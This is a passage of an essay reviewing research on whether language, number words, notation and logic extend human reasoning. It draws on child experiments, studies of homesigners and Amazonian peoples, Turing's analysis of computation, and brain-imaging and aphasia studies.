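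Other three-year-olds first had a short training session in which the experimenter called the objects "daddy", "mommy" and "baby". They were right 89% of the time with simple objects and 79% with detailed ones, about as often as five-year-olds who had not heard the labels. "Big", "little" and "tiny" also helped. Names that carried no information about order, such as "Freddy", "Max" and "Bobby", did not help, so hearing the objects named was not enough. Four to six weeks later, the children who had heard the relational words were still better at the task.

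The children already knew that daddies are bigger than mommies and mommies are bigger than babies, at least in stories and toy families. The words probably got them to apply this familiar order to new objects rather than teaching them a new relation. This is a smaller effect than creating a concept, but it matters for open-ended problem-solving because people often fail on unfamiliar problems despite knowing something that would help.

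Gentner and Jeffrey Loewenstein found a similar benefit with two boxes, each with a card on top, one on a shelf inside and one underneath. Children saw the winning card at one box and had to find the card in the same place at the other. At three and a half, they did much better if the experimenter had said "I'm putting this on the box" rather than "I'm putting this here". At four, they no longer needed the help. When the experimenters made the task harder by adding objects that matched in the wrong places, four-year-olds failed with or without the words, but the words helped children who were nearly five or just over. "Top", "middle" and "bottom" helped more than "on", "in" and "under". This is what one would expect if children were using the words' meanings, because the first set forms a single ordered scale.

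Gentner acknowledges that ordinary children can eventually do all the tasks without hearing the words, so the labels may only have brought forward an ability that was coming anyway. She replies that older children may have internalized the words and no longer need to hear them, which is possible but hard to test in children who all speak. In 2003, she therefore relied on chimpanzees to show that symbols make a lasting difference. Gentner and Christie (2008), in *Relational language supports relational cognition in humans and apes*, still held that humans need a symbol system to make their relational ability work. The results from baboons and crows make that argument much weaker for simple relations.

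Evidence suggests that the benefit continues into adulthood. People are bad at remembering earlier situations that share only a relation with the present one, even when the memory would help. Gentner reports a study in which adults read a passage and later read another with the same structure but different characters. They were more likely to remember the first if the two passages used words with the same meaning, such as "ate" and "consumed", than if they used loosely related ones, such as "munched on" and "gobbled up". If people use one term for the same relation wherever it occurs, they have a better chance of recalling an old solution. Technical vocabulary may help experts in this way.

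She also responds to Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a word without already having the concept. Learners may start with an implicit sensitivity to a relation, as infant chimpanzees do with sameness, and a word may then make the relation explicit enough to use elsewhere. Further concepts can come from analogy. A child who knows that lungs let people take oxygen from air can learn that gills let fish take oxygen from water, and so understand what gills do before knowing what they look like. Fodor could reply that the child already had the concepts "oxygen", "water" and "let". For open-endedness, though, it would be enough if words helped people build useful concepts that they would otherwise not have built, even if none of the basic ideas were new.

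### Names for categories and their features

Labels might also help people learn ordinary categories. In 2007, Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland asked students to learn which of 16 drawn aliens to approach and which to avoid. The two types looked similar, but one had a flatter base and a small ridge on its head. After each choice, a bell or buzz told students whether they were right, and some then also saw or heard the alien's type, "leebish" or "grecious". The names added no information, yet students who got them learned faster. Showing students where each type lived did not speed up learning. The difference in learning rate was moderate (partial eta squared = 0.07), accounting for about 7% of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained.

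This result may not be reliable. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated the second experiment online with 76 adults and found no sign that labels sped up learning. Participants who heard the labels were 4.6 percentage points more accurate than those given no labels, and those who read them were 3.9 points less accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. However, participants were older than the original students and did worse overall, and the analysis treated each person's nine scores as if they came from nine people, which makes differences in learning rate harder to detect. Even so, Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, also say they could not replicate the key result.

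*Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* presents a computational model that may explain why the effect appears only sometimes. In the model, a label leads the learner to expect a certain kind of category, which speeds up learning when the category is of that kind and slows it down when it isn't. This fits the idea that a label picks out one dimension, since picking out the wrong one would make learning harder.

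The evidence that names help people learn categories is stronger for names of a category's features than for names of the category itself. Zettersten and Lupyan (2020), in *Finding categories through words*, found that people learn categories more easily when the features that define them have familiar names. *Using Language to Discover Categories*, an earlier version of the work, describes two experiments, one with colours and one with shapes. People learned to sort the pictures faster and more accurately when the colours or shapes were easy to name in English than when they were harder to name, even though the sorting rule was equally complex in both conditions.

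Zettersten and colleagues (2023), in *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning*, extended this to 97 children aged four to six and 90 adults, using colours that are easy to name, such as red, and colours that aren't, such as mauve. The benefit of easily named colours, measured as the difference between averages in standard deviations (d), was 1.06 for adults, which is large, and 0.57 for children in the last block of training. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words were better at learning the categories that used those colours. A child with a large vocabulary may just be a better learner, but the result also fits the paper's explanation that a name lets people form and test a compact hypothesis, such as "it's the red ones".

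Having a word for a feature seems to help people find a rule quickly. People can see mauve without a word for it, and could learn to sort by it with enough practice. But when a problem is unfamiliar and has many features, whether someone solves it at all may depend on how many ideas they can easily state and test.

### People who grew up with little language

Experiments in which only some children hear a helpful word can't show how lacking such words for years would affect someone. The closest evidence comes from homesigners, deaf children who could not learn speech and whose hearing parents had not exposed them to a sign language. In 2013, Gentner, Aslı Özyürek and colleagues reported two studies of homesigners in Istanbul. In the first, homesigners did not use their gestures to express where one thing was in relation to another. In the second, homesigners did worse on a spatial mapping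 task than hearing Turkish children who had scored about the same on a different cognitive test. This matching makes it less likely that the homesigners were just behind in general. Lupyan and colleagues cite the work as part of their case that language transforms human thinking.

But homesigners miss much more than spatial words. Hearing children spend years being told where to find things and where to put them back, and they usually get more out of school. A child who missed all that might be worse at noticing matching positions even if words had no direct effect on thinking. The study is more convincing because it fits Gentner's experiments, in which words were the only difference between groups of hearing children.

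A second body of research concerns false beliefs. In the usual test, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. To predict where the character will look, the person taking the test has to recognise that the character believes something untrue. Nicaraguan Sign Language gave researchers a rare chance to study this ability, because deaf children created the language after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s and 1980s, and later groups of children made it richer.

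In a 2009 study, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared adults who had learned an early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language as children with younger people who had learned a later form. The older signers had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they did poorly on a false-belief test that required little language. The younger signers did better, although they had lived among other people for less time. Over the two years of the study, signers who learned more of these mental-state signs also improved at understanding false beliefs.

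A lack of social experience can't easily explain these results, since the people with more social experience did worse. A general lack of schooling can't easily explain them either, because both groups had attended school with other deaf children. Dana Gagne and Marie Coppola reached a similar conclusion in 2017 about adult homesigners, who had been able to watch people interact all their lives but still failed tests of false-belief understanding. This suggests that watching people isn't enough to develop that understanding.

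How language helps is still unclear. A sign for "think" might give people a way to represent beliefs, as Gentner's theory would predict. But people who learn such signs also start talking about what others think, and Lupyan and colleagues point out that we mostly learn other people's thoughts by being told them. The Nicaraguan signers could have benefited from the sign itself, from what others told them, or from both. The studies can't separate these effects because, in ordinary life, people who learn the signs also use them in conversation.

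The Nicaraguan adults also give the best indication of whether the effects are permanent. They reached adulthood without much mental-state vocabulary, yet some of them improved when they acquired it, so missing the words in childhood had delayed the ability without ruling it out. Once people have the ability, they may no longer need language for it, since Lupyan and colleagues note that adults with aphasia show no pronounced loss in understanding other minds. For spatial reasoning, we can't distinguish a delay from a lasting limit by comparing children, and homesigners may catch up as hearing children do. The effect on exact number seems more lasting, because people without number words struggle with it even when everyone around them counts.

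## What do numerals, logic and mathematics add to ordinary language?

Working with exact numbers is the best-documented ability that seems to depend on particular words. Without counting, people can recognise up to three or four objects exactly and estimate larger amounts, with errors that grow in proportion to the amount. Infants and many other animals share both abilities. To detect estimation, researchers calculate the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their average. When people estimate, it stays at roughly 0.15 however large the amount, so their answers for 20 objects typically miss by about three.

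### People without number words

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers along the Maici River in Brazil. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) asked seven Pirahã adults to lay out as many batteries as he had put on his side of a table. They did fairly well with up to three objects. With the largest sets, they were right about three-quarters of the time when the two rows ran side by side, and almost never in several harder tasks. Their average answers were still nearly perfect, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.15, as it is for college students who are estimating. Gordon saw this as a rare case in which a language determines what its speakers can think.

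In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) tested what the Pirahã number words mean. When they started with one spool of thread and added more, people used *hói*, which was thought to mean "one", only for the single spool. When they started with ten spools and took them away, people used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", so Pirahã appears to have no word for any exact number.

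The researchers also gave 14 Pirahã adults matching tasks with spools and balloons. This time they got 54 of 56 trials right when they could see both rows side by side. They got only 24 of 56 right when the row of spools pointed away from them, and also 24 of 56 when the researchers hid the row. When an experimenter dropped the spools one at a time into a cup, they got 12 of 36 right.

A person can match a visible row of spools by putting one balloon next to each. They need to know that one balloon too many is a mistake, but they don't need to know the total. The other tasks require people to keep track of an exact amount across space or time. Frank and colleagues called number words a "cognitive technology" for remembering and comparing particular quantities, and concluded that these words do not create the idea of exact quantity.

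The side-by-side result is disputed. In *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, Caleb Everett (2013) reports that 14 other Pirahã adults got only 32 of 56 trials right in a retest. He thinks they understood the task, because their errors followed the usual pattern for estimation. In MIT's *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, the 2008 team's laboratory points out that people would also produce that pattern if they thought a roughly equal row was good enough. Everett and his co-author suspected that the people who succeeded in the earlier test had benefited from counting lessons. The laboratory replies that none of them knew any count words and that they still failed the tasks that required memory. Success is more informative than failure here, because people are unlikely to match ten objects repeatedly by luck.

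### Blocking English speakers' number words

If number words are a tool, people who have them should do worse when they can't use them. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation* (Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2012), 35 English speakers did the same tasks while repeating radio news aloud. The table gives the percentage of correct trials for both groups.

| Task | Pirahã adults | English speakers repeating speech |
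|---|---|---|
| Match a visible row side by side | 96% | 91% |
| Match a visible row with uneven gaps | 89% | 97% |
| Match a row pointing away | 43% | 86% |
| Match a hidden row | 43% | 84% |
| Match objects dropped into a cup | 33% | 54% |

In the cup task, the English speakers' errors had the same pattern as the Pirahã's, which suggests that both groups were estimating. English speakers did much better than the Pirahã when a row was hidden or pointed away. They reported trying to group the objects mentally, to pair them one by one and occasionally to count despite the interference. The Pirahã may therefore have lacked practice with such strategies, in addition to lacking number words.

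A second experiment used only the cup task. Accuracy was 66% when people repeated speech while watching the objects go into the cup, and 87% when they did so only while laying out their answer. This suggests that number words matter most when people take in a quantity.

In the studies of disoriented adults in the room with one blue wall, the distracting tasks may have differed in difficulty. The researchers avoided this problem in the third experiment by adjusting a verbal and a spatial memory task for each of 24 students until both interfered equally with a visual search. The students then reproduced the number of flashing dots with 72% accuracy during the verbal task and 86% during the spatial one. This difference is good evidence that adults use words to keep track of exact amounts, not just that they need to concentrate.

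### People surrounded by numbers

The Pirahã also have no currency, units of measurement or records of age, so they may do badly because exact amounts rarely matter to them. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues therefore studied four adult homesigners in Nicaragua, who had jobs, earned money and could compare the values of coins and notes (*Number without a language model*, 2011). For comparison, they also tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language.

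In the matching tasks, the homesigners were right 93% of the time with up to three items and 33% with more. With the larger sets, the hearing Nicaraguans scored 91% and the American signers 94%, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains the difference. When homesigners retold stories, they held up more fingers for larger groups, but often not the right number. For example, one held up nine fingers for ten sheep.

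Another task tested whether the homesigners knew that a group has an exact size. The experimenter put objects into a box and held up fingers to show how many there were. She then stirred the objects, left them alone, removed one or doubled them. When the number had not changed, the homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time. When it had changed, they never repeated it, and they adjusted their answer in the right direction on 92.5% of trials. They evidently understood that removing one object from nine leaves a different number, but they had no reliable way to work out what that number was.

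The homesigners could also raise one finger for each object they saw and use their fingers to build a matching set. But when the experimenter knocked on their fist several times and they had to knock back the same number of times, none of them kept count on their fingers, even though doing so would have helped most in this task.

### When the limit is a person's own count

The Tsimane' of Bolivia allow a comparison within one culture, because their language has a full number system but some adults know only part of it. In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) tested 30 adults. Half could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and half could count past 40. Participants had to match a row of pebbles with another row at right angles to it. The researchers varied the number of pebbles to find where each person switched from exact matching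 to estimating.

Young (2022), in *We're only able to mentally represent an exact number ...*, reports that people who could count past 40 began estimating at 28 pebbles on average. The others began at 7 on average and never above 11. All but one person began estimating at or below the highest number they could count to.

The researchers didn't assign anyone to learn more number words, so people who counted further may also have had more practice with exact amounts. But practice alone does not easily explain why people's limits fell within their own counting ranges. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words* reports that even when the rows were parallel, people who could not count past 40 were right only 70% of the time with more than five pebbles, while those who could were always right. They could have solved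 this task by pairing objects one by one, so people do not always think of doing that.

da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words*, tested 12 speakers of Awetý, whose number words describe counting on the body. The expression for six describes crossing over to the other hand, and the one for twenty means "our feet are complete". On tasks that required no spoken answer, the speakers averaged between 88% and 97% correct for numbers up to 20, and the researchers found no reliable difference from 12 Portuguese speakers. The result fits a link between counting range and exact matching, but the tests stopped at 20. A sharp drop at 21 would have been much stronger evidence.

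### Forming the idea or keeping track?

Some evidence suggests that people can manage without number words. A Columbia University project on deaf Nicaraguan adults found that some who had no memorised count list could work out the exact size of large sets in certain situations. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group* reports that in Australia, children whose languages have no words for high exact numbers did as well as English-speaking children. They used spatial strategies where the English speakers relied on language. But Frank and colleagues point out that the English-speaking children got fewer than half of simple sums such as 3 + 1 right. If those children weren't using their number words effectively, we can learn little from the equal scores about whether such words help.

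Whether the concept of exact number requires words depends on what one means by it. One meaning is the understanding that every collection has an exact size, which changes when an object is added. The homesigners understood this without a conventional language, and the Pirahã who matched rows exactly seem to have understood at least part of it. Being able to count does not guarantee this understanding, since MIT reports that some Tsimane' children could count but did not understand exact equality. Others understood it even though they could not count.

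To have the idea of exactly 17, however, people seem to need a symbol that stands for the total and a reliable way to get from the objects to the symbol. The symbol need not be a word. Edward Gibson, one of the researchers in the Tsimane' study, told Medical Xpress (2022) that fingers could serve the same purpose, and an abacus can too. So number words are mainly a tool for keeping track of quantities, but without some such tool people cannot reliably think about a particular large number.

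Calculation depends on keeping track of numbers in this way. The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have no words for numbers beyond five. *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004) reports that they can compare and add large amounts approximately but fail at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five.

### What written numerals add

Suppose a hall has 28 rows of 347 seats. Counting them at one seat per second would take about two hours and 42 minutes. With written numerals, a person can find the total in about a minute.

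In the usual notation, the value of a digit depends on its place, so 347 means 3 × 100 + 4 × 10 + 7. Because 28 is 20 + 8, the problem splits into two easier ones:

347 × 28 = (347 × 8) + (347 × 20)

To multiply 347 by 8, one works from right to left:

1. 8 × 7 = 56. Write 6 and carry 5.
2. 8 × 4 = 32, plus the carried 5 makes 37. Write 7 and carry 3.
3. 8 × 3 = 24, plus the carried 3 makes 27. Write 27.

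This gives 2,776. To multiply by 20, one writes a 0 and multiplies by 2 in the same way, which gives 6,940. One then adds the two results column by column:

```
     347
   ×  28
   -----
    2776
    6940
   -----
    9716
```

The method replaces one large calculation with six multiplications of single digits and a few additions. There are only 36 products to memorise, since multiplying by 0 or 1 is trivial and 3 × 7 equals 7 × 3. Addition needs a similarly small table. At each step, the person only has to think about two digits and perhaps a carried digit, because everything else is written down. Without paper, they would have to remember 2,776 while working out 6,940, which is hard.

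The same table works for numbers of any length. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers is tedious because it takes 400 digit products instead of six, but no step is harder. The person doesn't need to imagine 9,716 seats, or even know that the numbers refer to seats.

Spoken English already divides 347 into hundreds, tens and units. Written Arabic numerals put these in columns, so a person can find the right digit by its position. This depends on the notation as well as on writing. In Roman numerals, 347 is CCCXLVII, and the columns don't correspond to powers of ten, so this method doesn't work.

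### Why logic applies to any subject

Logic is general for a similar reason. Consider an argument about a lamp:

- If the fuse has blown, the lamp is off.
- The lamp is not off.
- Therefore, the fuse has not blown.

Now consider one about arithmetic:

- If 9,716 is divisible by ten, it ends in zero.
- 9,716 does not end in zero.
- Therefore, 9,716 is not divisible by ten.

Both have the form "If P, then Q; not Q; therefore not P", which logicians call *modus tollens*. The form is valid because the conclusion can't be false when both premises are true. If the conclusion were false, P would be true. Q would then also be true by the first premise, which contradicts the second. This reasoning doesn't depend on what P and Q are about, so it applies to statements about fuses, numbers or anything else.

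A similar-looking form, "If P, then Q; Q; therefore P", is invalid, because the lamp may be off for another reason, such as someone switching it off. People who have learned to tell the two forms apart can check arguments on subjects they know little about. But they can't use logic alone to check the premises. If the lamp has a backup battery, the first premise is false and the argument proves nothing about the fuse.

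Ordinary languages already have words such as "if", "not" and "every". Formal logic adds a notation that separates meanings which ordinary sentences can blur. "Everyone trusts someone" could mean that each person trusts somebody or other, or that there is one person whom everybody trusts. Predicate logic, which has symbols for "every" (∀) and "there is" (∃), writes these differently:

- ∀x ∃y (x trusts y)
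- ∃y ∀x (x trusts y)

The second statement implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second. The same is true in mathematics, where every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. Someone who confuses the two orders will make the same mistake about trust and about numbers, and can correct it in both cases by learning one rule.

### Turing's clerk

The strongest theoretical argument that symbols can make a limited mind general-purpose comes from Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936), which analyses what a human clerk does when calculating with pencil and paper. Turing assumed that the clerk uses a finite set of symbols, can see only a few at once and has a finite number of possible states of mind. The symbols in view and the clerk's current state determine the next step, which is to change a symbol, look at a neighbouring square of the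 paper or enter a new state.

Very few rules can cover endlessly many cases. To add one to a number of any length, for example, the clerk starts with the last digit and follows these instructions:

- If the digit is anything from 0 to 8, replace it with the next digit and stop.
- If the digit is 9, replace it with 0 and move one place to the left.
- If the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

To add 1 to 1,299, the clerk changes both 9s to 0s and the 2 to a 3, which gives 1,300. The clerk could keep counting forever without learning another rule.

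Unlimited paper is essential for counting without an upper limit. Suppose a clerk without paper can be in only *k* different states of mind, and has to remember how many objects have gone into a cup. There are *k* + 1 possible counts from 0 to *k*, so at least two of them must leave the clerk in the same state, unable to tell them apart. Any finite memory has this problem, but a clerk who can always make another mark on paper avoids it.

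Turing also showed that one fixed set of rules is enough for every computation. The clerk's paper can hold a description of any other set of rules, so the clerk needs only the rules for looking up the next instruction and carrying it out. In modern terms, a single computer can run any program. Most experts accept that Turing's definition of computation covers everything a person could calculate by following explicit rules, because the other serious attempts to define computation, including one that Alonzo Church published the same year, cover exactly the same calculations. The claim is not a theorem, because "following explicit rules" is an informal idea.

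This means that a mind doesn't need a separate inborn ability for each kind of calculation. If it can follow instructions and has somewhere to write, it can in principle carry out any of them. Language helps with both, since people usually learn the instructions in words and record the intermediate results in symbols. Theorists have proved related results about language models that write out intermediate steps.

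### What the clerk still lacks

Turing's argument does not cover how long a computation takes. Suppose a problem involves 60 yes-or-no choices and the only known method is to try every combination. A clerk who checked one combination per second would need about 37 billion years to get through all 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A faster method may exist, but Turing's argument gives no reason to expect one.

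It also doesn't explain where the right procedure comes from. Turing's clerk receives the rules from someone else, whereas people facing a new kind of problem often have to invent them. Mechanical search can't always replace invention. A clerk could list every proof in predicate logic in order of length, and would eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one. If there is no proof, the search may never end. Turing and Church each proved that no procedure can tell, for every statement in predicate logic, whether it has a proof.

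The ability to follow any procedure also doesn't help someone decide which problem to work on. Multiplying 28 by 347 to get 9,716 is useful if a hall has 28 rows of 347 seats. If the hall has 347 seats and 28 of them are broken, the person should subtract. To choose the right operation, people have to understand the situation before they write down any numbers. Turing's argument covers only carrying out a method once someone has found it. Open-ended problem-solving also includes noticing that something is a problem, describing it in a workable way and finding the method.

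### Tools outside the head

In *Magic Words* (1998), the philosopher Andy Clark treats language as a tool that complements the brain. He thinks the brain works largely by recognising and completing patterns, and is not naturally good at long chains of exact steps. Words and writing turn hard problems into ones that suit pattern recognition. In long multiplication, for example, each step requires only recognising a familiar pair of digits.

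Clark describes how people write things down to remember them, put up labels and signs so they don't have to work out where things are, and make plans so they don't have to reconsider every decision. They also rearrange notes and drafts to work out an argument. Once people have put a thought into words, they can look for its weaknesses and ask how to improve it. Clark thinks this ability to think about one's own thoughts may depend on language.

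He compares the process to the growth of mangroves. Trees usually need land to grow on, but a mangrove can take root in shallow water and trap mud until an island forms around it. In the same way, he suggests, words sometimes come first and thoughts build up around them.

Carruthers held that some thoughts consist of sentences. Clark's view requires only that the brain use words and symbols as objects, not that it think in language, so it is compatible with brain-imaging evidence that mathematics makes little use of the language network.

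External symbols also let people share knowledge. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, argue that written language made global "communities of knowledge" possible, in which people rely on a great deal of knowledge they don't have themselves. They give the example of printed tables of astronomical sightings, which, along with the compass and the sextant, made long-distance navigation more accurate. A navigator could use the tables without repeating the observations.

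The main objection is that notation helps only a mind that can already use it. In *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, Wiltsche and Archer agree with Clark that symbols extend thought beyond the head, but deny that language creates the structure it expresses. They argue that someone who notices a scratch on a red car already grasps the car as a thing with properties, and that the sentence "the car is scratched" puts this into words.

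The number studies give the objection some support, because they show that a tool can be available without being of much use. The homesigners had fingers, money and neighbours who counted, yet they didn't develop a general method of counting. Frank and colleagues noted in 2008 that other animals don't acquire human arithmetic even after extensive training with number symbols.

Notation still matters despite this objection. The unschooled Nicaraguans who could count did far better than the homesigners, and the abilities Turing's clerk needs are modest compared with what the clerk can do with paper. The objection is stronger as a point about origins. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and place-value numerals are younger, but people had the ability to learn both before anyone invented them. Notation can explain much of the growth since then in what people can work out, but not why people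 were able to invent it and teach it to one another.

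## Can adults reason without language?

Most people learn arithmetic and logic partly through words, but they may not need words to do either afterwards. Fedorenko and colleagues think that adults don't need them, and that language is mainly for communication.

### Language as a code for sending messages

Part of their evidence is that languages look like efficient codes. Common words tend to be short, which saves effort. Words that depend on each other also tend to stand close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. In the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between words that depend on each other add up to 13 in English word order and 15 in Japanese order. Word orders that mix the two patterns, such as putting verbs after their objects but prepositions before their nouns, give totals of 20 or 22, and few languages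 use them. Across 37 languages, these distances were shorter in real sentences than in the same sentences with the words scrambled.

Chomsky has argued that language must serve mainly for thought, because ambiguous words and sentences would hinder communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what listeners already know. Ambiguity would be harder to explain if language were mainly for thought, because people's own thoughts don't seem ambiguous to them.

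All this is good evidence that communication has shaped languages, but languages could still have other uses. Arabic numerals are convenient for telling someone a quantity, and people also use them to calculate.

Fedorenko and colleagues also point out that good language does not guarantee good reasoning. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have intellectual disabilities of varying severity, yet their language appears close to typical. This suggests that language is not enough for thinking, but it could still be necessary. The more important question is therefore what people can do when they have lost language or are not using it.

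### Finding the language network

To see whether reasoning involves language, researchers must locate the language network in each person's brain. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity. The person reads sentences one word at a time, then lists of pronounceable but meaningless invented words. Only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so areas that respond more to them than to the lists belong to the language network.

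The researchers look in five broad regions of each participant's left hemisphere. In each region, they select the 10% of points that show the clearest difference in response between sentences and invented words. They then measure how the same points respond during a reasoning task. Selecting points separately for each person is more precise than using an average brain, because the language network and the multiple demand network both have areas in the left frontal lobe.

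The selected points are also distinct from the areas that Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke discovered in the nineteenth century. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, Broca's area plans speech movements, Wernicke's area recognises speech sounds, and neither responds to meaning.

A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the person needs it for the task. Severe aphasia provides a more direct test. If adults need grammar for some kind of reasoning, people who have lost their grammar should fail at it. The loss has to be severe, because someone with mild aphasia might reason with whatever language remains. Few people have aphasia this severe, so studies of them are very small.

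### Rules, arguments and patterns

Many philosophers have thought that logic in particular depends on language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this with both methods in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning ...*. They scanned 29 adults, who each did at least one of three reasoning tasks.

The list task tested induction, or inferring a general rule from examples. Participants saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. They typed an answer for each new list and learned whether it was right. After eight problems, the researchers revealed the rule and asked participants to apply it to two more lists. The 40 rules included adding 2 to every number, removing repeats and rotating the list by three places. The researchers could separate finding a rule from applying one by comparing the first eight problems with the last two.

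The syllogism task tested deduction by asking participants to judge whether a conclusion followed from two statements about, for example, a block's size and colour. The easier arguments used *modus ponens* ("If P, then Q; P; therefore Q"), and the harder ones used *modus tollens*, the form of the earlier argument about the lamp. Half of the arguments contained invented words, as in "If the tep is ag".

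In the pattern task, participants looked at four images and chose the one that did not fit. They could solve the easy puzzles at a glance, but for the hard ones they had to guess a rule (induction) and then use it to eliminate options (deduction).

The table shows how much more strongly the language network responded to the first condition in each comparison than to the second, as a percentage change in the scanner's signal.

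| Task | Comparison | People | Difference in language network | Did the multiple demand network respond more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Sentences and invented words | 29 | 1.55 | Not relevant |
| Lists | Finding a rule and applying it | 17 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Syllogisms | Harder and easier arguments | 23 | −0.04 | No |
| Patterns | Hard and easy puzzles | 17 | 0.15 | Yes |

Only the differences for reading and lists were statistically significant, and the difference for lists was about a sixth the size of the one for reading. Even when people were searching for a rule, their language network was no more active than when they read meaningless words.

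The syllogisms produced strong activity in the language network, as expected, since participants had to read them. But the network was no more active for the harder arguments, although people were slower and less accurate on them. This suggests that people use the language network to read the premises and other areas to draw the conclusion. One weakness is that the easier and harder arguments both require deduction, so the comparison would miss any logical work the language network did equally for both.

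The multiple demand network did not respond more to the harder syllogisms either. The researchers searched the whole brain and found several frontal and parietal areas, distinct from both networks, that responded more. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to have a single centre that could fill the general-purpose role some people give to language.

### Two men with severe aphasia

Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Both had great difficulty telling who did what in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". They did the list task on paper, with the same kinds of rules, and took a standard test in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern.

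S.A. solved 19 of 25 list rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. G.S. drew diagrams to explain some of the rules he had found. On the pattern test, S.A. got 25 out of 30 and G.S. got 26. These scores are 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages, or roughly in the top 1% and top 4%.

Two people are enough to refute the claim that adults must build sentences to discover abstract rules, because neither man should have been able to do this if the claim were true. But the results can't show that losing language didn't impair their reasoning, because their scores, though high, may have been even higher before their injuries.

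The two men did not do the syllogisms, because they could not have read them. The pattern test requires some deduction but does not isolate it. The evidence that adults can do pure deduction without language therefore comes mainly from the scans. Kean and colleagues call for non-verbal tests of deduction and acknowledge that language areas might contribute too briefly for fMRI to detect.

They also state that their research does not address how children acquire logical concepts or learn to reason. Both men had used language for decades before they lost it. Kean and colleagues describe mixed evidence on how logic starts. Inductive reasoning seems to appear very early. Some researchers report that infants can reason about "either A or B" before they talk, while others find that children still fail simple problems of this kind at two and a half. These failures might mean that children need language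 first, or only that they need more self-control and working memory for the tasks.

### Arithmetic, advanced mathematics and falling blocks

S.A. apparently also took part in an earlier study of arithmetic, *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005), along with two other men who had severe aphasia, S.O. and P.R. None of them did better than chance at telling "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". But they understood that order matters in arithmetic. With pairs such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, they got 40, 35 and 37 out of 40 right.

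The men also understood brackets, which work much like one phrase inside another. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. The men each solved between 43 and 52 of 64 such problems, and none made more than four errors by ignoring the brackets.

S.A. could match spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the correct numerals only 46% of the time. He still got 19 out of 20 on addition and on multiplication, so he can't have relied on spoken number words to calculate. He read numerals perfectly and could write down intermediate steps. This fits the evidence from people without number words, which suggests that exact calculation needs some system of symbols but not necessarily a spoken one.

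In 2005, S.A. could still match 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture and write the names of 24 out of 60 pictured objects. His case is therefore much better evidence that adults can reason without grammar than that they can reason without words. Gentner's and Lupyan's proposals depend largely on words.

Professional mathematicians also seem to do their work outside the language network. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 mathematicians and 15 specialists in the humanities and social sciences while they judged whether advanced statements were true. Mathematical statements activated a consistent set of areas on both sides of the brain only in the mathematicians. The same areas responded to algebra, analysis, topology and geometry, and they lay outside the language areas. Dehaene (2017) thinks advanced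 mathematics "recycles" areas for time, number and space. But the mathematicians had to understand each statement before they could judge it, and they had spent years learning mathematics from books and lectures.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*, tested a more everyday ability, predicting how objects will fall. They showed 40 adults videos of unstable towers of blue and yellow blocks on a floor that was half red and half green. Participants judged which half more blocks would fall on or, as a comparison task, whether the tower had more blue or yellow blocks. They were about equally accurate on the two tasks (85.5% and 86.2%). The language network responded only 0.11 more during the falling task than during the color task, compared with a difference of 0.99 between sentences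 and invented words.

The study also shows why it helps to find the network in each person separately. On maps that combine data from many people, areas for physical reasoning overlap with areas for language. When the researchers located the areas in each person, the language areas barely responded to the towers, and the physical-reasoning areas did not respond more to sentences than to invented words.

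The tower results provide little evidence about open-ended problem-solving, however. Our ancestors had to deal with falling objects, so evolution could have equipped people to predict them. Kean and colleagues did not test reasoning from the laws of physics, which people learn through language and mathematics, and they say that such reasoning might work differently.

### Patients who lose both

S.A. and G.S. are not typical of people with aphasia. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game-Based Approach to Re-Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* (2026) notes that a high proportion of people with aphasia have substantial difficulties with numbers, although some keep their skills. Larger studies of reasoning find a similar pattern.

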